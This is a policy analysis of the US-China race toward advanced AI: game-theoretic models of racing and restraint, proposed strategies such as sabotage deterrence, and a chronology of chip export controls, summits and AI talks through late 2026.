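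As in the basic stag hunt, a country also needs more trust in its rival to hold back if doing so alone would hurt it more. But if a mutual race is worse for the country than being dominated by its rival (R is below UN), it should hold back whatever the rival does. Some people would accept domination to avoid human extinction, but governments have rarely been willing to put anything ahead of their own survival.

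Building capability changes both how much a country needs to trust its rival and how much it reasonably can. Suppose Washington builds defences that raise UN from 0 to 0.5, which lowers the trust it needs from 33 to 20 per cent. If Beijing sees the programme as a bid for a decisive lead, and the chance that it will hold back drops from 40 to 15 per cent, that chance goes from above the required level to below it. Washington then has a reason to race that it did not have before. It could avoid this by building defences that do not frighten Beijing.

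### What the danger has to cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models the danger as a loss separate from the result of the race. Each of two countries develops AGI at either a steady pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either has hurried, both lose c. The countries are equally likely to come first if they choose the same pace. If only one hurries, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

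Against a steady rival, a country that hurries gains an expected

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both countries can settle on the steady pace, but both can also settle on hurrying. Once the rival is hurrying, the danger exists anyway, so a country that joins in gains g at no extra cost. It follows that a country should keep to the steady pace only if the chance that its rival will do so is above g/c. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, g is 1.8. With c at 3, the country needs 60 per cent trust, and with c at 6 it needs 30 per cent.

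A severe shared danger therefore makes restraint possible but not certain. Restraint becomes somewhat easier if a second country rushing ahead adds to the danger. Root (2026) also found that including risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*).

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree about the danger. Suppose instead that Washington puts c at 6 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will hurry whatever Washington does, and if Washington knows this, it will hurry too. Persuading Beijing that the danger is real could then achieve more than any promise of good intentions. But the leading country would gain by exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down, so its warnings will be more convincing if Chinese scientists can repeat the experiments behind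 them.

In a longer version of the model, the countries earn ordinary income from AI until AGI arrives. If g is 1.8 and c is 1, rushing is tempting, but steady development can still last if it earns more in the meantime. When AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, steady development has to earn a country 0.09 more per round than rushing alone would. At 50 per cent it has to earn 0.8 more, and at 80 per cent 3.2 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches. It may already be hard, since companies that release better models sooner usually earn more.

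Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a disaster would have to be for a pause to serve a country's own interests. They value a safe victory at 1 and assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. They chose that figure after surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The table uses their formulas for a contest in which the loser gets nothing and a fairly small advantage is usually enough to win.

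| Cost of a disaster, compared with the value of a safe victory | Evenly matched countries | Leader has a 90% chance of winning if both choose the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead can make the leader careful and the laggard reckless, because the laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes big risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of similar races, adds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it has caught up.

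Roussel and colleagues' model makes a pause look more attractive than it probably is. In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence later with no risk of disaster, but a real pause would delay the benefits and might end with the technical problems unsolved.

### Building a lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. He thought a healthy lead would let it use some of that lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage and put more work into safety. It could then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength.

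Race models give some support to the idea that a lead lets a country develop AI more safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity between the teams (e) is set to 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 also raises the leader's safety level by 0.3. A country that is behind can't gain safety this way because it has no lead to give up.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would remain under control. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

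Defenders can reply that these problems would be worse if China led, which is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one but does not show that racing makes the United States safer than mutual restraint would. Racing also reduces the time for safety research that a lead is meant to provide. Suppose researchers would normally have 12 months to study one generation of AI before the next arrived, and racing cuts this to six. If racing gains the United States a three-month lead and it spends all of that time on safety, researchers have nine months, still three fewer than they would have had without racing.

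American companies lead each other by much less than the United States leads China. A company that slows down could fall behind a domestic competitor, so the government would probably have to make them all slow down together. Officials would also have to decide how large a lead is enough, a question that Qian found nobody in Washington could answer clearly.

A leading country could also give up part of its advantage to get an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar, since most members gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In the paper's model, when the rewards of leadership are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. The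 US-China gap may be too small, but nobody has measured the model's upper and lower limits.

### Threatening sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that major powers should deter each other from trying to build superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that came close. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. States would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and keep military strikes as a last resort. They could continue to compete on less advanced AI.

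This kind of deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because neither side has to trust the other's promises. Each holds back because it expects a bid for dominance to fail. But both have to know which actions would provoke a response and believe they will be safe if they avoid them. The strategy therefore faces the assurance problem, and the two sides need some engagement to settle what the threat covers.

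Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the strategy could work for long. They expect that developers will eventually not need huge data centres, which are the easiest targets to find and disable. Governments would also protect their projects better. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only military strikes would remain, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was close to superintelligence might start a nuclear war.

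Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, but they think a country might take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A threat that is believable only at the last moment would do little to prevent earlier steps. Supporters can answer that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine which risk is greater.

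Overall, they think deterrence might slow AI development and give researchers and diplomats longer to find solutions, or the threats might cause so much hostility that cooperation becomes impossible. The second outcome seems more likely if the threats come before any agreement on inspection, because a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its data centres.

### Refusing to race

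Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first, two assumptions that might lead the United States to race. But if both are true, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to go to war before the winner finishes. The race would also increase the risk that the winner loses control of what it has built, and it could undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) and that cooperation is the better strategy.

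The usual objection is that if the United States does not build superintelligence, China will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, criticizes this reasoning for treating racing as the best choice whatever the rival does. But the objection can hold without that assumption. Even in a stag hunt, where every country does best if all cooperate, a country should race if it is confident that the others will. Abraham and colleagues' model gives the same result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they regard such certainty as unrealistic because the rival's choice depends partly on what it sees the country doing.

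Another objection is that leaders may not share these assumptions. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such dismissal makes preventive war less likely but also makes governments less careful. Even leaders who take superintelligence seriously may take large risks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI.

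Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against an all-out bid for a decisive lead and much weaker against ordinary competition. If AI brings large economic gains but no such lead, a rival has far less reason to go to war, and the United States has less reason to rush. A country can also refuse to race without leaving itself defenceless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's terms, this strategy raises UN. Its effect on Beijing would depend on how defensive the chosen weapons looked.

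### Policy games

Officials may not behave like the players in these models, so researchers also put people into imagined crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Each scenario presents an immediate crisis for American national or economic security that also signals larger changes to come. Led by a simulated national security adviser, participants discuss what the events mean and how the United States should respond. *Infinite Potential* covers a scenario called Two Moonshots.

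Such exercises can reveal problems that equations leave out. Participants may discover that no agency has authority to act, that they cannot tell an accident from an attack, or that nobody knows whom to call in Beijing. The exercises are much weaker evidence of what China would do, because they examine the crisis from the American side. Their designers also decide how large the lead is and how dangerous the technology has become, while real governments would be arguing about both.

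Researchers could learn more by giving many groups the same crisis scenario and changing one fact at a time. If groups told that China was two months behind took more risks than groups told it was a year behind, that would support Armstrong and colleagues' warning about close races. Including Chinese participants would help show whether an American offer to slow down seems as generous to the Chinese side as it does to the American side.

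## What the United States and China have built and offered since 2022

Since 2022, the United States and China have competed over AI while talking to each other about it, and both governments call their own measures defensive. Their responses to each other are real examples of the reactions that policy games have to invent.

### Chip controls and first talks, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China cut off military talks with the United States. On 7 October Washington introduced its first broad export controls on advanced chips. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture the ones critical for military advantage. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, and BIS restricted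 those too on 17 October 2023.

Beijing also combined pressure with offers. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. The day after BIS tightened its controls that October, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called on countries to cooperate on AI safety and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

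President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to restart the military talks and begin government talks on AI. American officials had first tried out terms for the military talks in "Track Two" meetings, where experts from both countries talk unofficially, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*.

The AI talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Their one concrete agreement came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later Washington restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted about 140 companies, most of them Chinese. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and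 antimony to the United States.

### Plans and bargains in 2025

Both governments published AI plans in July 2025, three days apart. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, called for more data centres, more exports of American AI to friendly countries, stricter enforcement of the chip controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan in Shanghai, along with a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. The Chinese plan seems much more cooperative, but it dealt only with international governance. The AI Plus policy, which Beijing set out in detail a month later, is a fairer comparison with the American plan.

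American policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials responded by questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent.

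Between these sales decisions, the two countries came close to a spiral of retaliation. In late September Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and on 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi, but they met in South Korea on 30 October and suspended the newest measures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would effectively eliminate its rare-earth controls and stop retaliating against American chip companies. But Washington had also suspended the subsidiaries rule, so Beijing had learned that retaliation could get an American export control paused.

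### The Beijing summit and the copying dispute

When Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls had not been a major subject of the talks, Japan Today reported in *Trump says Xi is 'all business' as talks resume after Taiwan warning*. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, listed few major new deals and described the underlying rivalry as unchanged.

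By July the two governments were planning AI talks for September, with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the talks to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Relations over AI worsened before those talks began. Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of distillation in February, and in September it said it had disrupted campaigns by several developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and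 has attributed them to changes in the model's architecture. The Trump administration threatened sanctions, and Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook".

Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute. The American companies hold the account records that would prove their case, and they compete with the companies they accuse. Even if Moonshot's explanation is true, it does not clear the company, because a laboratory can improve its architecture and still train on a rival model's answers. The dispute mattered to the talks mainly because it gave Washington a grievance to set against China's complaints about chips.

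### Calls for a slowdown

In mid-September, a week before Xi was due in Washington, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced models. Neither government took up the idea. Trump refused to slow development, and KPBS reported that the proposal "did not go over well in China". Dario Amodei's version would have kept the chip controls, so Chinese readers could easily see it as a plan to keep China in second place. Trump suspected China of wanting to stop American progress. Each side therefore had reason to think a slowdown would mainly benefit the other.

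Trump's position softened a little after the Shenzhen summit in November. At the summit, he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Afterward, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). These statements are compatible if he meant light rules that each country applies to its own companies, but they leave little room for a shared limit on development.

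The two presidents also describe the competition differently. At the White House in September, Xi said it should be a healthy race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, rather than a contest with winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. China concedes nothing by describing it this way, since it is the country catching up. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. If he believes this, he has a strong reason to develop it quickly.

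### The September summit and the incident channel

Bessent proposed the incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, under which each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent wanted the two powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", and described the channel as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's first account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the American proposal.

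Within a week both governments had announced the channel. In a text reprinted by Tulsa Today as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House said the two governments had agreed to establish it. The White House also announced the "super intelligence" dialogue and promised that the next exchange would take place by November. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore a way of sharing information, with its scope and operation still unclear two months later.

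Before the channel could do much good, the governments would need a common threshold for reporting, a deadline, and people on each side with the authority to answer. They would also have to decide whether an incident at a private laboratory counts, since most of the strongest models are in private laboratories. A government that reports a serious failure tells its rival something about what its models can do, so each will be tempted to report late and say little.

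On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised session had taken place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or treated the conversation in Shenzhen as the session. China's commerce ministry was more open about the trade talks, saying that the new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November.

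The unofficial talks look livelier. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, took part in several on AI in Beijing and Shanghai over the summer and sensed a "shared vulnerability". Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, noticed that Chinese participants had become more willing to talk even though they thought China was behind. But the Americans worry most about cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese think more about political stability and making their own hardware. Some participants also say the Trump administration gives these meetings less attention than its predecessors did, which makes it harder to turn their ideas into policy.

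### The rule on rented chips

The October 2023 US controls barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies rented the computing power of chips they could not buy, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

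In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies kept building capable models, including DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. The two governments also cooperated on AI safety. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI.

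BIS issued the new rule on 16 November and said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written and directed it (BIS, 2026). An agency rarely attributes its own rule to others in this way. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign of a split within the government. Critics had accused the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling a crackdown on chip smuggling, though Bessent later played down his differences with Lutnick.

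Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a very small cluster for a leading laboratory. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

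The rule also covers a foreign customer that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers must find out who uses a data centre. If the owner refuses to say, BIS will presume the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. These details come from Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

Shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except those between approved companies.

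The main exemption is for compute that a Chinese company uses only to recommend products or content. The operator has to tell BIS which company it serves, how much compute it provides and how it verified the use. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, where ChinaTalk believes the largest operator's main customer is TikTok's owner. Chips that rank videos can train a language model at other times, and Chris McGuire warned that a broad interpretation of the exemption would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

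Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that they must have obtained a licence by then, not merely applied for one. The firm also finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. If it applies to each, a data centre could rent the equivalent of 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence.

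The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS now maintains that renting computing capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it used to advise that its regulations did not cover such rentals, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Some operators built data centres on the basis of that advice. WilmerHale point out that BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have them.

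### How much compute China could lose

Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, but they are in larger clusters than most chips inside China. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that rented chips supply a third of the compute Chinese laboratories could use to train their most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

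ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later China's advanced compute reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. It expects a delay of slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule stops. The share it stops depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much leaks through intermediaries. The table multiplies these together, assuming that the rule covers 95 per cent and using illustrative rates for approval and leakage.

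| Licences approved | Remaining compute that leaks | Rented compute stopped | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 77% | 8 months |
| 30% | 30% | 47% | 5 months |
| 60% | 50% | 19% | 2 months |

Enforcement therefore matters more than the rule's wording, and ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will be strict. About a week after BIS issued the rule, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia until Washington closes that gap. Delaying China's access to compute would probably delay its models by less time, because Chinese laboratories can also learn from American ones.

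ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents released in the House on 19 November. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s. Together, these facts suggest that Chinese companies want H200s and that Beijing's preference for Chinese chips is the main obstacle to buying them for use in China.

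### Reported effects on Chinese laboratories

Some companies cancelled or paused business with Chinese customers before or soon after the rule appeared. In early November, after US officials raised concerns, Oracle called off a deal that would reportedly have let Tencent use 100,000 chips for five years. The rule also stopped chip factories from certifying for themselves that a Chinese customer's design needed no licence. TSMC and Samsung then began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

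Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but is late, and an unnamed source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. An unnamed person familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. The rule is unlikely to be the only cause of GLM-5.5's delay, because the model was due the same month the rule took effect. American efforts to stop distillation may have contributed. Kyle Chan expects those efforts to slow updates to existing models first, and he expects the loss of rented compute to do more harm to the large training runs behind new models.

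The harm will also vary between companies. Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese alternatives. He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

Bob Chen, an investor in Shanghai, called the combination of chip limits and action against distillation a short-term "total lockdown". His essay about the darkest hour for Chinese AI circulated widely before disappearing from the internet. But he described the industry as worried rather than depressed, and said the restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Companies that only build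 products on existing models have noticed little difference. Chan expects the American lead to grow in the near term and China's industry to become less vulnerable later, which would make the rule most useful to Washington in its first year or two.

### China's response

On 17 November China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked for consultations but promised countermeasures if Washington should "insist on going its own way", as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The commerce ministry also said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. No published agreement limited American chip controls, and Greer had openly excluded them from the talks, so the ministry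 presumably meant the presidents' general promise of stability.

The next day Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome at the airport in Shenzhen. China's account of their meeting on 19 November did not mention the chip rule, though Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once. Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Chinese officials blamed the rule on divisions within the Trump administration and so had a reason to stay close to the president. She also warned that new rare-earth controls would destroy the trade truce.

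On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain advanced robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called this a tit-for-tat response to the restrictions the United States placed on foreign robots in July. The controls apply mainly to robot dogs and other legged machines that meet certain criteria, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms or being able to run at 20 kilometres an hour. Most two-legged humanoids are exempt, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. Chan told AP that the controls were part of a wider effort to manage technologies in which China leads.

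The robot controls are therefore probably not the countermeasure that Beijing had threatened two weeks earlier. Such detailed technical rules usually take longer than that to write, and by 5 December China did not appear to have presented any measure as its answer to the chip rule. On 1 December its commerce ministry was still complaining that the restrictions were meant to suppress Chinese AI, The Business Times reported in *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The ministry was also replying to a warning about the risks of doing business in China, which the United States had issued on the same day as the robot controls.

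Beijing may have held back because it feared further controls, because it wanted something to bargain with at the next summit, or because the rule helps Chinese chipmakers. Its public behaviour would look the same in each case.

### What the presidents agreed on military AI

Accounts of the Shenzhen understanding differ in scope. VOA reported that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement. Bessent described it in more than one way in a single television interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his words alongside Xinhua's account.

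| Account | What it says | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | One kind of decision |
| Bessent, first version | Humans are always involved in any military decision that AI makes | Every military use of AI |
| Bessent, second version | No major military operation begins without a human involved | The start of large operations |
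| Trump | The two sides will have "joint guardrails" | Unspecified |
| Xinhua | Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control | AI in general |

Bessent's second version would allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets after a commander orders an attack, but his first would not. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions and presents human control as something Xi called for, not as a commitment by both presidents. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

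The vagueness leaves both armed forces free to continue what they were doing. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) cites a Reuters report from the same month that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military uses for humanoid robots. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Commanders under pressure to decide faster could come to approve whatever a machine recommends unless the two governments define which decisions people must make.

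### Where the two tracks met

The major American chip controls have all come close to a meeting between the two presidents.

| American measure | Nearest meeting | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Bali, 14 November 2022 | 38 days before |
| Tighter controls, 17 October 2023 | Woodside, 15 November 2023 | 29 days before |
| Memory controls, 2 December 2024 | Lima, 16 November 2024 | 16 days after |
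| Remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 days before |

China did not cancel any of these meetings. When it did suspend talks, the reason was Taiwan. It suspended military talks in 2022, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 after American arms sales to the island. The clash of October 2025 came closest to an exception, but it was Trump who threatened not to meet. This pattern counts against the claim that chip controls and talks cannot coexist.

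The record is weaker evidence that the combination works. The talks survived the November rule for at least the following weeks, but they had not required either government to give up any capability. An incident channel, an exchange of testing methods and a statement about human involvement let both sides keep all their chips, models and weapons, so even two expansionist states could accept these terms. The record also does not show what the talks might have achieved without the controls.

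Keeping export controls off the agenda protected the talks from the most bitter dispute between the two countries, but it also meant that China could not get what it most wanted and so had little reason to offer more. The two issues were never fully separate, because the Treasury leads the American side in the AI talks and also helped to write the chip rule. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, whose department had also worked on the rule, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported. Having one official handle both issues should make American policy more consistent. But He Lifeng now has to discuss shared safety with Bessent, who calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says that the best defence against them is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

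Chinese scholars have been cautious about the results. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year's meetings, but said it would not change America's choice to compete and that China should not "harbour excessive illusions". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would judge the results by whether the presidents' agreements became working arrangements that let officials settle disputes without another summit.

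Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce expires on 10 January, soon after a new Congress takes office. Democrats in that Congress want stricter chip controls. The licence deadline is 17 February. If BIS enforces it, Chinese companies will start to lose compute they already use, and Beijing will have to decide whether to carry out its threat.
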